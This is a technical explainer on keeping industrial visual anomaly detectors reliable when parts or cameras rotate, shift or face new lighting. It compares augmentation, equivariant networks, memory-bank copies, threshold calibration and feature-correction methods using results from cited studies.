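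### Why turning the feature maps is not enough

A spatial transformer can also sit deeper in the network and rotate feature maps instead of the image. Deeper features make a part's pose easier to recognise, but Finnveden, Jansson and Lindeberg (2020) show in *Understanding when spatial transformer networks do not support invariance* that transforming feature maps cannot, in general, undo a rotation of the image.

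*Inability of spatial transformations of CNN feature maps to support invariant recognition* (2020) gives a full proof and illustrates it with a network that has one feature map for the letter W and another for M. If a picture of a W arrives upside down, the M map responds. Rotating both maps by 180 degrees moves the response to the right place but leaves it in the M map, so the layers that follow still receive an M. No other rotation would help, because it would take the features from the wrong part of the picture.

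Shifts are an exception and can be corrected, because they move a response within its map without moving it to another map. Rotations can also be corrected if the features do not change with rotation, but such features discard the direction of edges, which later layers often need.

Finnveden and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits rotated by up to 90 degrees in either direction, and separately on shifted digits. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the digits' angles after the module's predicted correction. Without correction, angles distributed evenly over that range would have a standard deviation of 52 degrees.

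| | Remaining spread of angles (degrees) | Errors, turned digits (%) | Errors, shifted digits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spatial transformer | – | 1.71 | 1.61 |
| Turns the image | 23.2 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Turns the feature maps | 47.2 | 1.32 | 1.16 |
| Turns the image, shares a layer with the classifier | 18.7 | 0.98 | 1.13 |

The module that worked on feature maps barely corrected the angle, although it handled shifts about as well as the others. It still reduced errors on rotated digits, and Finnveden and colleagues could not explain why. The last design avoids the problem with angles and still benefits from deeper features, because its localisation network reuses the classifier's first layer but the design rotates the original image rather than the feature maps.

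Finding the right angle isn't the main difficulty. In a test on plankton photographs, a module placed after the network's second layer learned to turn an example organism to a standard angle, but the network's error rate was 22.3%, versus 21.5% for the design that shares layers and turns the image.

The same limit helps to explain the results of RegAD, a detector from Huang, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Registration based Few-Shot Anomaly Detection*. RegAD learns to align features on other products and then needs only a few good images of a new part. With two good images, adding spatial transformers after each of three blocks of layers raised its average AUROC from 83.0% to 85.7% on MVTec AD, and from 52.8% to 63.4% on MPDD, a collection of painted metal parts photographed in varying positions and orientations. Shifts alone gave most of the gain on MPDD, where transformers that could only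 shift the features reached 62.3% and those that could only rotate them reached 57.7%.

RegAD scored only 52.5% on screws with two good images and 63.4% with eight. A lack of images can't be the whole reason, because TDG+, another detector in the comparison, scored 98.8% with two. A follow-up method in *Few-Shot Anomaly Detection via Category-Agnostic Registration Learning* (2024) still places its spatial transformers inside the network. For parts that lie at any angle, FYD's approach of turning the image first is better justified.

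### When a turned part is the defect

A detector that ignores rotation gives an image x and its rotated copy R(x) the same score. If x shows a correctly mounted part and R(x) shows a wrongly mounted one, no threshold can reject the second without also rejecting the first. Straightening every image first has the same effect, because it makes the two images nearly identical before they reach the detector. Straightening hides the defect when a needle is tilted, but a bent needle can still be detected because rotation doesn't change its shape.

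Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev (2026) measured this conflict in *SubspaceAD*, using the MVTec AD transistor, which has to sit in one orientation. SubspaceAD takes DINOv2 features from as few as one good image and finds the main directions in which they vary. A patch's anomaly score is the squared length of the part of its features that lies outside those directions. For most types of part, the method adds 30 randomly rotated copies of each good image, but by default it does not add them for the transistor.

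Adding rotated copies widens the range of what counts as normal. Suppose the features of upright edges vary along only one direction, and a turned edge has a component of 450 along another. Without the copies, all 450 is left over, so the turned edge gets a high score. Adding them makes the second direction part of the normal range, so nothing is left over and the score falls to zero.

| Transistor, image-level AUROC (%) | One good image | Two | Four |
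|---|---|---|---|
| Good images left upright | 96.6 | 96.7 | 96.3 |
| Rotated copies added | 89.1 | 92.6 | 93.4 |

The one-image result with rotated copies had a standard deviation of 7.5 points over five runs that used different good images. The average of the five runs is therefore uncertain by about 3.4 points, so the drop of 7.5 points is probably real, but its size is approximate. The localisation results varied less. With four good images, the score for outlining defects fell from 72.7% to 64.4%, with standard deviations of about 1.5 points. These scores cover all the transistor defects, so they don't measure what share of the turned transistors the detector missed.

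Zheng and colleagues drew the same distinction when they made a harder version of MVTec AD by randomly rotating, flipping and zooming the images. They did not rotate or flip the transistor images because the transistor's orientation is specified.

Inspection software can avoid the conflict by recording the part's angle first, rejecting the part if the angle exceeds the tolerance, and only then straightening the image to look for scratches. Bundscherer and colleagues similarly suggest giving the alignment values to the classifier, because it may be unable to recognise a rotated print from straightened images alone.

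They also plotted the alignment angle of the bottle prints over time. It rose and fell in a regular wave, which the factory's quality experts attributed to deviations in the manufacturing process. The team proposed treating departures from this wave as a sign of a problem, but could not test the idea because they had not been able to save every image and few bottles had rotated prints. The angle is a promising anomaly indicator, but this study does not show how many faults it would catch.

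### Did the camera turn, or the part?

Suppose a part is turned by α degrees from its correct position, and a knocked camera turns the whole picture by another β degrees. The part then appears at an angle of

observed angle = α + β

An image that shows only the part gives only the sum of the part's angle and the camera's angle. An observed angle of 5 degrees could come from a crooked part and a straight camera, a straight part and a crooked camera, or a part at 8 degrees and a camera at −3. A better network cannot separate the two angles because these cases can produce identical images. Shifts in position have the same problem.

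A mark or edge on the fixture, which turns only with the camera, gives β directly.

| Part appears at | Fixture appears at | Turn of the part | Turn of the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0° | 5° | 0° |
| 5° | 5° | 0° | 5° |
| 5° | 2° | 3° | 2° |

The mark has to be long enough to give a precise angle. An error of one pixel at the end of a 20-pixel arrow changes its angle by about 3 degrees, but the same error on a 400-pixel fixture edge changes the edge's angle by only 0.14 degrees. A plain straight edge looks the same after half a turn, so the best combination is a long edge for precision and a small arrow to show which way is up.

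The software can align the image to the fixture instead of the part. This corrects any rotation of the camera but leaves rotation of the part visible, so the detector can still reject a crooked transistor. This method works only if the fixture stays in place.

To judge whether the print on a bottle is crooked, the software would have to compare it with something on the bottle, such as the edge of its base, if one is in view. A rotating axis holds each bottle in front of a fixed camera, and the bottles always sit slightly differently, so a print can look crooked because the whole bottle leans. Bundscherer and colleagues note that it is hard to tell a turned bottle from a turned print. A mark on the machine would show only whether the camera had moved.

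### Choosing for a particular part

| Orientation of good parts | Example | How to align | Rotated copies of good images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Screws scattered at any angle | To the part | Useful if there are few good images |
| Fixed | Transistor on a board | To the fixture, with a limit on the part's angle | No |
| Symmetrical | Hexagonal nut, washer | To the nearest position that looks the same | Only turns that change the picture |

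For a hexagonal nut, the nearest matching position is never more than 30 degrees away, so a larger correction is a sign that the alignment has failed. A washer needs centring but no turning. If a stamp or notch breaks the symmetry, the part belongs in one of the other two rows, depending on whether the specification fixes the mark's position.

As with the metal nut, being able to rotate an image of a screw does not mean it can also be mirrored, because mirroring makes a right-handed thread look left-handed.

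Researchers who add rotated copies often decide by hand which categories to rotate. *AnomalyDINO* (2024) calls this the "informed" setting, as opposed to an "agnostic" one that rotates the reference images by default. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) follows the informed policy and rotates only hazelnuts and screws, arguing that the other 13 MVTec AD categories have a standard orientation. Yet Bergmann and colleagues photographed the metal nuts at random rotations, and Seok and Kang also count them as misaligned. Researchers therefore disagree about which parts have a standard orientation, even in a well-known public dataset.

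*DuoAD* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses unlabelled images from the line to decide automatically whether to allow a change such as rotation. The software summarises each image as a vector and calculates the average similarity S between images, then repeats both steps after applying the change. It accepts the change if the new average is at least S/(1 + τ), where τ is a chosen tolerance. With S = 0.90 and τ = 0.05, the limit is 0.857. Screws that already lie at all angles would be about as similar after random rotation as before, so the software would allow it. Transistors that all point the same way would become less similar, so the software would probably reject rotation.

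This test detects how parts usually lie, which may differ from how the specification requires them to lie. If an operator happens to place every washer with its stamp at the top, the images suggest a fixed orientation that the specification doesn't require. A small polarity mark on an otherwise symmetrical component may barely affect the summary vector, so the software could allow a rotation that reverses the component. An engineer should therefore check the automatic choice against the part's drawing.

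## Can training or network design make a model less sensitive?

Engineers can try to make the model less sensitive to a turn or shift instead of straightening the images. They can train it on altered copies of images, average its predictions over several versions of an image, or change the network itself. Each method covers only some changes, and any method that makes the model insensitive to rotation can also make it miss a wrongly mounted part, such as the transistor in the previous section.

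### Training on altered copies

In data augmentation, the software applies a random change to each training image, such as a turn of up to 15 degrees, and keeps the original label. Training then favours weights that give the same answer for every version of an image. The network's structure stays the same, so nothing ensures that a model trained on turns of up to 15 degrees will correctly classify images turned by 90 degrees. Augmentation doesn't guarantee consistent answers even within the training range. Azulay and Weiss found that one-pixel shifts still changed the labels predicted by networks trained on shifted crops.

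Training with random variation also works for preprocessing, as *SysNoise* showed by randomly mixing decoders and resizers. However, it can reduce accuracy on unaltered images. The ImageNet network that Engstrom and colleagues trained with random turns and shifts lost ten percentage points.

Ashraf (2026), in *Visual Anomaly Detection in Production Line*, got a different result on a small inspection dataset. The images show reflective steel sleeves about 5 cm long, photographed with a cheap webcam and a ring light. The detector, SimpleNet, was trained on 340 images of good parts. It learns to tell the features of good parts from the same features with random noise added.

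| Changes in the training copies | Image-level AUROC (%) | AU-PRO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 74.0 |
| Brightness and contrast by up to 5% | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| Turns up to 15 degrees, shifts, zooms, mirroring, brightness and contrast by up to 15% | 75.1 | 68.8 |

Most of the improvement came without rotating or shifting the images. The strongest augmentation setting had the highest AUROC but outlined defects less accurately, which fits Ashraf's warning that heavy augmentation makes the detector accept a wider range of images as normal.

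The test set had 53 defective sleeves but only ten good ones, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 7 points. The 18-point gain is probably real, but the further 4 points could easily be due to chance. The test images were also unaltered, so the experiment shows how augmentation affects normal operation but provides little evidence about a camera that has been knocked out of position.

### Adding copies to a memory bank

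A detector that compares patches with a memory bank can use altered copies without any training, by rotating and mirroring the good reference images and storing the copies' patch features too. With eight copies spaced 45 degrees apart, a part at any angle is within 22.5 degrees of one of them, but the bank is eight times as large and takes longer to search.

Tang and colleagues measured the effect with a single good image per product, using features from DINOv2 and DINOv3.

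| Image-level AUROC (%) | DINOv3, no copies | DINOv3, turned and mirrored copies | DINOv2, no copies | DINOv2, turned and mirrored copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screw | 56.8 | 90.0 | 62.1 | 86.8 |
| Macaroni2 | 61.0 | 69.4 | 71.9 | 77.0 |
| PCB1 (a circuit board) | 77.3 | 92.3 | 83.7 | 88.4 |
| Capsule | 92.8 | 91.9 | 90.9 | 89.4 |
| Transistor | 93.4 | 92.4 | 92.1 | 92.9 |
| Average, MVTec AD | 95.2 | 97.5 | 95.6 | 97.2 |
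| Average, VisA | 90.9 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 92.5 |

The screws gained most because they lie at all angles and a single image shows only one angle. With DINOv3, the automatic test from the previous section accepted rotation for the screw and rejected it for the transistor in all five runs. Using this test to choose the copies, instead of adding all of them, changed the averages by only +0.2 points on MVTec AD and −0.1 on VisA.

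*AnomalyDINO* reports a similar gain for screws, from 65.6% to 89.2% with one good image. But turned copies lowered detection performance for three circuit boards (PCB1, PCB2 and PCB3) and Macaroni1, and slightly for the transistor. Some of the defective boards have bent connectors. A turned copy of a straight connector can resemble a bent one, so the bent connector has a close match in the bank and gets a low anomaly score.

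The two studies disagree about PCB1, and their methods differ in too many ways to tell why. For example, *AnomalyDINO* masks the background, while Tang and colleagues add mirrored copies. Both effects could also occur at once. AUROC pools all the defect types, so it can rise because good boards score lower even while bent connectors become harder to find. An engineer should therefore check each defect type separately before adding copies. *AnomalyDINO* notes that the copies become unnecessary with enough good images at different angles.

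### Averaging over several versions of an image

Test-time augmentation leaves the trained network alone. The software makes N altered versions of each incoming image, runs the network on all of them and averages the probabilities:

average = (1/N) Σ softmax(f(Tᵢ(x)))

Here x is the image, Tᵢ is the i-th change, f is the network, and softmax converts its totals to probabilities.

Suppose a classifier gives an upright needle a 98% probability of *OK*, and gives the other three quarter turns of the same image 65%, 40% and 61%. The average is 66%. If the needle arrives sideways, the software gets the same four numbers in a different order, so the average is still 66%. Averaging makes the result exactly invariant to quarter turns, but it lowers the upright needle's probability of the correct answer from 98% to 66%, because three of the four versions look unlike anything in the training set.

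For a map of defects, the software has to undo the transformation on each output before averaging: (1/K) Σ Tₖ⁻¹(f(Tₖ(x))). *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) uses six versions of the image: the original, two mirror images and rotations by 90°, 180° and 270°. None of these needs interpolation. A square has eight such symmetries, and these six leave out mirroring across the two diagonals, so rotating the image can still change the averaged map in ways other than rotating it.

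The computing time grows in proportion to the number of versions of each frame. If a network took 10 milliseconds per frame, the 18 shaft frames of a Bosch needle would take 0.18 seconds. With eight versions of each frame, they would take 1.44 seconds, which may be too slow for the line.

Averaging a model's predictions over altered copies of an image can greatly reduce accuracy. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, tested four models, all trained without altered copies, on three collections of medical images. Averaging over 50 versions of each image, with random turns, crops, mirroring, colour changes and blur, lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and collection. A ResNet-18's accuracy on tissue images fell from 87.0% to 55.4%. The only gain was 1.6 points, on skin lesions.

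In the detailed results, most models' accuracy dropped sharply with one altered version and then partly recovered as more were averaged, although according to the abstract the loss grows with more versions. This pattern suggests a consistent error rather than random noise, which averaging would remove. Including the original image helped when there were few versions. With one altered version, a small convolutional network lost 37.0 points on the tissue images without the original and 8.6 with it. With ten or more versions, the altered ones dominated the average and most of this benefit disappeared.

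Medeiros used images of only 28 × 28 pixels, in which a 15-degree turn changes a large share of the pixel values. Losses on full-size factory images are probably smaller. Still, many inspection models also train on parts in one orientation, which is what made averaging harmful in this study.

In *FleXray* (2026), which outlines structures in X-rays, averaging over 16 versions of each image barely changed how well the outlines matched the correct ones, but it substantially reduced the number of structures drawn where none existed. The full system combines five networks, so it needs 80 passes per image. *Segmentation Confidence for Arbitrary CNNs* (2026) averages over mirrored versions only for networks trained on mirrored images, and warns that other networks may do worse with this averaging. The same restriction is sensible for inspection.

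### Blurring before skipping pixels

Zhang's anti-aliased pooling is designed to make pooling less sensitive to small shifts. It still takes the maximum, but blurs the result before skipping values. The blur replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, wrapping around at the ends. The table continues the example from the second section.

| | Values | Average |
|---|---|---|
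| After the maximum | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| After the blur | 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Kept for the original image | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75 |
| Kept after a one-pixel shift | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 |

Without the blur, the averages were 0.5 and 1. The blur makes them equal because its weights cancel the component that alternates from pixel to pixel. But the two kept rows still differ, so a later nonlinear step can make the averages differ again.

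To blur before skipping positions, a strided convolution must run its filter at every position. With a stride of 2 in both directions, this quadruples the layer's computation, so Zhang left the first strided convolution in ResNet-50 unchanged.

On ImageNet, Zhang measured how often two random shifts of the same picture received the same label. Blurs 2, 3 and 5 pixels wide raised this consistency by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 points for ResNet-50. They also raised accuracy on normal pictures by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Using ResNet-101 instead, which has twice as many layers, raised consistency by only 0.6 points but accuracy by 1.2.

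A test on the small CIFAR-10 photographs measures the effect of the blur separately from that of augmentation. It uses a VGG network, a blur 7 pixels wide, and shifts that wrap around the image edges.

| | Accuracy, unshifted (%) | Accuracy, shifted (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooling | 91.6 | 87.4 | 88.1 |
| Blurred pooling | 93.0 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
| Ordinary pooling, trained on shifted copies | 93.4 | 93.8 | 96.6 |
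| Blurred pooling, trained on shifted copies | 93.2 | 93.2 | 98.8 |

The blur made the network more consistent even without shifted images in the training data. When training included shifted copies, the blur still raised consistency by 2.2 points but slightly lowered accuracy.

Azulay and Weiss tested these networks and found a much smaller improvement on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. For images unlike the training set, a one-pixel shift still changed the label up to 20% of the time. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) points out that blurred pooling is not strictly shift-equivariant, and proposes a method that is, at least for a single pooling step.

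The blur can also weaken the response to small defects, which is a drawback for inspection. A one-pixel speck with a response of 1 keeps that peak after ordinary max pooling, but with the 3-pixel blur in both directions the peak falls to 0.56. Retraining may compensate, and accuracy on photographs did rise, but recognising an object in a photograph rarely depends on one pixel. A factory that looks for hairline cracks should measure how many defects the model misses with the blur before adopting it.

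A factory may not have to train a network from scratch, because Zhang published anti-aliased versions of several common networks. A PatchCore user could extract features with one of these, then rebuild the memory bank and reset the threshold. Zhang lists nearest-neighbour search, which PatchCore relies on, as a possible application but did not test it.

### Filters in four orientations

Rotation-equivariant networks build the turns into the filters. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, describe a design that works as follows:

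1. The software makes four copies of each first-layer filter, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. All four share the same weights, and each produces its own feature map.
2. In later layers, each filter has weights for all four maps of every feature. To turn such a filter, the software turns the weights within each map and also moves them one place along the cycle of four maps.
3. At the end, the network takes the largest of the four orientation values for each feature.

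In the first layer, the response for a filter ψ, turned and shifted by g, is

response(g) = Σ f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y)

where f is the image and the sum runs over its pixels y. An ordinary convolution is the special case in which g is only a shift.

For a needle that is dark on the left and bright on the right, the four turned copies of the vertical-edge filter give 450, 0, −450 and 0. The network sets negative values to zero, which leaves 450, 0, 0 and 0. If the image turns 90 degrees anticlockwise, the values become 0, 450, 0 and 0. The response has moved to the next map, and its position has turned with the image. *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection* (2025) describes the same combined movement throughout such a network. A corner filter in the second layer still detects its two edges after the turn, because one of its turned copies matches their new maps and positions.

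The largest value is 450 in both cases. Turning the image by 90 degrees only reorders the four values, so their maximum, and therefore the final output, does not change. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) uses the same final step for tissue images, which have no natural top. It also describes a version with eight maps per feature, which covers mirroring as well as rotation.

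Taking the maximum after every layer, instead of only at the end, would discard the edge directions that later layers need. Cohen and Welling compared both designs with an ordinary network on handwritten digits rotated by random angles. The ordinary network misclassified 5.03% of the digits, the network that took the maximum after every layer 3.21%, and the one that took it only at the end 2.28%. All three had trained on rotated digits, so the design reduced errors beyond what augmentation alone achieved.

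The design also helped on CIFAR-10, where most objects are upright. In a 44-layer ResNet, rotated and mirrored filters lowered the error from 9.45% to 6.46%. When the training included mirrored and shifted copies of the images, the filters lowered the error from 5.61% to 4.94%.

The four-rotation network takes more computing time. Cohen and Welling halved the number of filters to keep the number of weights constant, but each filter produces four maps. Each layer therefore has twice as many input and output maps and needs about four times as many multiplications.

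### Angles between the copies

With four copies of the edge filter, a part turned by 45 degrees is halfway between the angles of two of them. The best-matching copy gives only 71% of the full response, by the cosine rule from the second section. More copies reduce this loss. The table also lists the errors on digit images reported in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (2019).

| Filter orientations | Furthest angle from a copy | Response left there | Error, turned digits (%) | Error, upright digits (%) |
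|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | – | – | 2.87 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 45° | 71% | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 22.5° | 92% | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 11.25° | 98% | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Eight orientations gave almost all the benefit, and errors on upright digits hardly changed. *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) describes an eight-orientation network as exactly equivariant at multiples of 45 degrees and approximately equivariant at other angles. On a pixel grid, equivariance is only approximate even at 45 degrees, because the software must interpolate both the image and the filters.

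Skipping pixels can also make a network respond inconsistently to quarter turns. If a layer keeps positions 0, 2, 4 and 6 of an eight-pixel row, a half turn (two quarter turns) moves those values to positions 7, 5, 3 and 1, so the layer drops them and keeps the values it previously skipped.

Rotation-invariant networks are a natural fit for wafer maps, which show the chips that failed on a disc of silicon, because a ring of failures is still a ring when rotated. *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (2026) mentions earlier networks of this kind for wafer maps. However, the gains above come from digits and small photographs, so they are weak evidence for similar gains on scratches or solder joints.

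Where orientation matters, an engineer can leave out the final maximum. The station can then use the four values to tell which way a part lies and reject it if the angle is wrong.

### Do large pretrained models already solve the problem?

DINOv2 lost 1.5 points of ImageNet accuracy when images were rotated by up to 30 degrees, about half as much as ResNet-50 lost. But the screw results of Tang and colleagues show that this robustness doesn't carry over to detectors that compare patches. Adding rotated copies to the memory bank improved results by 25 points with DINOv2 and 33 with DINOv3, which wouldn't happen if the features were invariant to rotation. Without the copies, DINOv3 did worse on screws than DINOv2.

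A patch's features also depend on its position in the image. *What DINO saw* tested this on 100 microscope images of materials that look much the same throughout. A linear formula could predict a patch's position from DINOv2's features alone with an R² of about 0.8 or more, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Some features were almost pure gradients across the frame, whatever the image showed. DINOv3 had the same bias, although its developers had chosen a different position encoding partly to avoid it. CLIP and some other models had much less of it.

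A patch of plain steel can therefore get slightly different features after a shift, which would raise its distance from the memory bank. It is unclear how much this matters for inspection, since DINOv2's score for labelling regions of photographs barely changed after a wrap-around shift.

Averaging features over rotated and mirrored versions of an image removes only part of the position bias, because a patch's distance from the centre stays the same in all of them. *What DINO saw* instead replaces the position encoding with one based on the distance between patches, and briefly retrains the model to reproduce its original features. The new features contain less position information and still work about as well for labelling regions.

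### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Changes covered | Retraining | Effect on unchanged images | Added work per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copies in training | The range sampled | Yes | From −10 to +0.1 points of accuracy on ImageNet, depending on the method | None |
| Altered copies in a memory bank | The angles and mirrorings stored | No, but the bank and threshold change | From −1.8 to +33 points of AUROC with one good image | A larger search |
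| Averaging over versions | The changes applied | No | From −31.6 to +1.6 points of accuracy for models trained without copies | One pass per version |
| Blurred pooling | Small shifts | Yes, or a published network | +0.7 to +0.9 points of accuracy for ResNet-50 | More work in strided layers |
| Four-orientation filters | Quarter turns, others roughly | Yes | Fewer errors on CIFAR-10, little change on upright digits | About four times the multiplications |
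| DINOv2 or DINOv3 features | Moderate turns of everyday objects | No, but the bank and threshold change | Depends on the model replaced | Depends on the model replaced |

When parts are loose and good images are few, adding copies to the memory bank is the easiest remedy to try, because an engineer can do it in an afternoon and remove the copies if the model gets worse at detecting a type of defect. Blurred pooling helps when the camera vibrates by a pixel or two, provided the defects are larger than the vibration. If images always arrive upside down, none of these methods is worthwhile, because software can rotate the images back exactly.

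## Can a few images from the changed line repair a detector?

A few good images from the changed line can restore much of a detector's ability to rank parts, but setting a reliable threshold requires many more. In tests by Cao and colleagues, who developed a repair method called Renormaly, adding four good images per changed condition to PatchCore's memory bank raised its average AUROC on RobustAD from 70.8% to 84.8%. An engineer needs another 299 good images to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 1%.

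An engineer can use new images in three ways. Resetting the threshold changes only the cut-off. Correcting the features changes the numbers the detector compares, and replacing or adding reference images changes what it compares them with.

### What each repair can restore

The table uses the earlier example, in which a new lamp moved the patches of both a good part and a defective part away from the memory bank.

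| | Good part's score | Defective part's score |
|---|---|---|
| Old lamp | 1 | 3 |
| New lamp, steady | 4.1 | 5 |
| New lamp, flickering | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Flickering lamp, its effect removed from the features | 1 | 3 |

Under the steady lamp, a threshold of 2 rejects both parts, and raising it to 4.5 separates them again. Under the flickering lamp, the good part scores higher than the defective one, so any threshold that passes the good part also passes the defective part.

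Removing the lamp's effect from the features restores the original scores. Adding defect-free images taken under the flickering lamp would do nearly the same, because these images vary in brightness and each new patch is likely to closely match one of theirs. Neither repair works if the defect changes the features the same way the lamp does, or if it is no longer visible in the new light.

### Setting a threshold from ranked good images

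An engineer can set a threshold without assuming a bell curve or any other shape for the scores. The engineer scores m good images from the changed line, sorts the scores and takes the r-th lowest as the threshold. Deng gives the confidence that the true false alarm rate is at most α:

confidence = P(Z ≥ m − r + 1)

Here Z is the number of the m images that belong to the highest-scoring share α of all good parts. Each image belongs to that share independently with probability α, and the r-th score is high enough if Z is at least m − r + 1.

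Suppose the engineer has 99 images, wants a false alarm rate of 1% and uses the highest score as the threshold. The true rate will be 1% or lower only if at least one of the images scores in the top 1% of good parts, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99⁹⁹, or 63%. There is a 37% chance that the true rate is above 1%, and a 14% chance that it is above 2%.

If the threshold is the highest score among 99 good images, new good images from the same source will exceed it 1% of the time, but only on average over all the sets of 99 that the engineer might have collected. The average is 1% because each of the 100 images, the 99 and a new one, is equally likely to have the highest score. The factory has only one set, and its threshold may be too low, in which case more than 1% of good images will exceed it.

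With the highest score as the threshold, the number of images needed for 95% confidence is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α), rounded up:

| Target false alarm rate | Good images needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

By the same formula, 99 images support a target of about 3%.

Using the highest score is risky if someone overlooks a defect in one of the images, because that defect's score may become the threshold. Using the second-highest score protects against one such mistake, but a 1% target then requires 473 images.

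Deng tested the method with 150 good images and a target false alarm rate of 10%. The threshold was the 142nd-lowest score, which should give an average false alarm rate of 9/151, or 6%. On ISP-AD, the measured averages were between 4.8% and 6.8% for nine combinations of detector and optical method. On images of magnetic tiles, five of six thresholds met the target and the sixth gave 12.3%. The method allows a threshold to exceed the target occasionally. The two tile detectors caught only about 37% of defects at these thresholds, so controlling the false alarm rate doesn't make a weak detector useful.

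The calculation holds only while later images resemble the calibration images. A set collected in one morning, for example, may not represent the evening light. The images also have to be independent, so 18 frames of one needle count as one part. Deng advises considering recalibration after any change to the detector, camera, lighting, tooling, material or process.

The calibration images must also be different from the reference images. If PatchCore's bank contains every patch of an image, that image scores zero, so calibrating on it would lower the threshold.

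### Adding reference images

Cao and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour detectors with four pretrained networks on RobustAD to find out whether the features or the references caused the losses. They left the networks unchanged and rebuilt the reference, using 16 good images from each changed condition in which the detector had lost at least 5 points. They also added 16 images to the reference for the original conditions, so that more data alone could not explain the gain.

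| Network | Average AUROC lost (points) | Median share of the loss recovered | Conditions where at least half returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 19.9 | 95% | 9 of 9 |
| DINOv2 | 39.8 | 93% | 9 of 9 |
| CLIP | 45.2 | 99% | 11 of 11 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 93% | 10 of 11 |

For example, if AUROC falls from 95% to 55% and then returns to 93%, the recovered share is 38/40, or 95%. Such high shares mean that the features could still separate good from defective parts under nearly all these changes, and that the detector did worse mainly because it was comparing new images with outdated ones.

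Adding even one new image to PatchCore's memory bank helped. On RobustAD, it averaged 78.6% with one image, 82.1% with two and 84.8% with four. On the AeBAD blades, its score rose only from 71.1% to 73.1% with four.

### Renormaly

Renormaly corrects the features of a detector that has a teacher and a student network, like EfficientAD. In this detector, the student learns from partly hidden images of good parts. The residual is the difference between the two networks' features at each position, and its average over the training images is the reference.

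The first correction needs no images from the changed line. The software alters the brightness, contrast, colour and shading of the training images, replaces their backgrounds, and finds the main directions in which the features move. For each new image, it computes the median size of the patch residuals along each direction. If the median is above the training level, the software shrinks all the patch residuals along that direction by the same factor.

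Suppose the median was 2 in training and is 6 in a new image, where a scratched patch has a value of 15. The software divides every value by three, so an ordinary patch drops from 6 to 2 and the scratched one from 15 to 5. The scratched patch is still 2.5 times the ordinary value. A small scratch barely changes the median, so the scratch itself doesn't trigger the correction.

The second correction uses one to four verified good images from the changed line. It calculates their average residual at each position and moves it towards the old reference. With so few images, part of the offset is chance, so the software applies only a fraction of it:

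w = 1 − (variance of the good images / k) / (squared length of the offset)

Here k is the number of images, and w cannot fall below zero. If the squared length of the true change and the variance are both 8, one image gives a squared offset of about 16 and a weight of 0.5, while four images give an offset of about 10 and a weight of 0.8. With two or more images, the software also stops counting the differences among them as deviations.

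| Average image-level AUROC (%) | AeBAD | RobustAD |
|---|---|---|
| Same detector, uncorrected | 84.1 | 83.0 |
| Renormaly, no new images | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| One new image | 90.2 | 88.2 |
| Two | 91.6 | 89.3 |
| Four | 91.7 | 91.3 |

Without new images, Renormaly outscored the best competing detector on RobustAD by 10.8 points, of which 8.4 came from the underlying detector and 2.4 from the correction. For a factory that already uses another detector, the 2.4-point gain is the more relevant figure. The correction added less than 5% to the computing time per image. It can also weaken the response to a defect, and defects smaller than one patch remained hard to outline.

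### SPARC

Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, use two to eight verified good images to correct the features of existing detectors, including PatchCore and PaDiM. The method has four steps:

1. At each position in the image, it calculates the average feature vector of the new good images.
2. It finds the directions in which these images differ from their average. With k images there are at most k − 1.
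3. For every later image, it removes the part of each patch's deviation that lies in those directions.
4. It applies the same correction to the stored training features and rebuilds the detector's reference.

Suppose two good images have the vectors (4, 1) and (8, 1) at some position. The vectors differ only in the first feature, which averages 6, so SPARC resets that feature to 6 in every patch at that position.

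| New patch | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good part, brighter than usual | (11, 1) | (6, 1) |
| Scratch that changes the second feature | (11, 4) | (6, 4) |
| Stain that changes the first feature | (15, 1) | (6, 1) |

The scratch is still detectable, but the stain now looks exactly like a good part. This loss occurs to some extent in real data. Han and colleagues found that the removed directions contained between 6% and 20% of the squared deviation of defective patches on their four datasets.

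If the new lamp moves all the good images by the same amount in some other direction, SPARC, unlike Renormaly, does not correct the offset, which stays in the average. Han and colleagues tried subtracting the average instead. Across all four datasets, this raised PatchCore's score from 82.4% to 86.4% but lowered AnomalyDINO's from 85.5% to 64.1%.

SPARC's gains on MVTec AD 2 look large with eight calibration images, but the dataset contains several photographs of the same part under different lighting, so a part could appear in both the calibration images and the test. Han and colleagues ran a second test that excluded every photograph of the parts used for calibration.

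| Image-level AUROC | MVTec AD 2, before and after (%) | Gain on unseen parts (points) | AeBAD, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 68.7 → 83.6 | 0.6 | 64.1 → 66.3 |
| PaDiM | 59.9 → 81.6 | 2.0 | 61.6 → 62.5 |
| *AnomalyDINO* | 71.7 → 82.0 | 0.7 | 71.7 → 73.5 |
| SubspaceAD | 70.9 → 85.8 | 5.4 | 73.6 → 88.1 |

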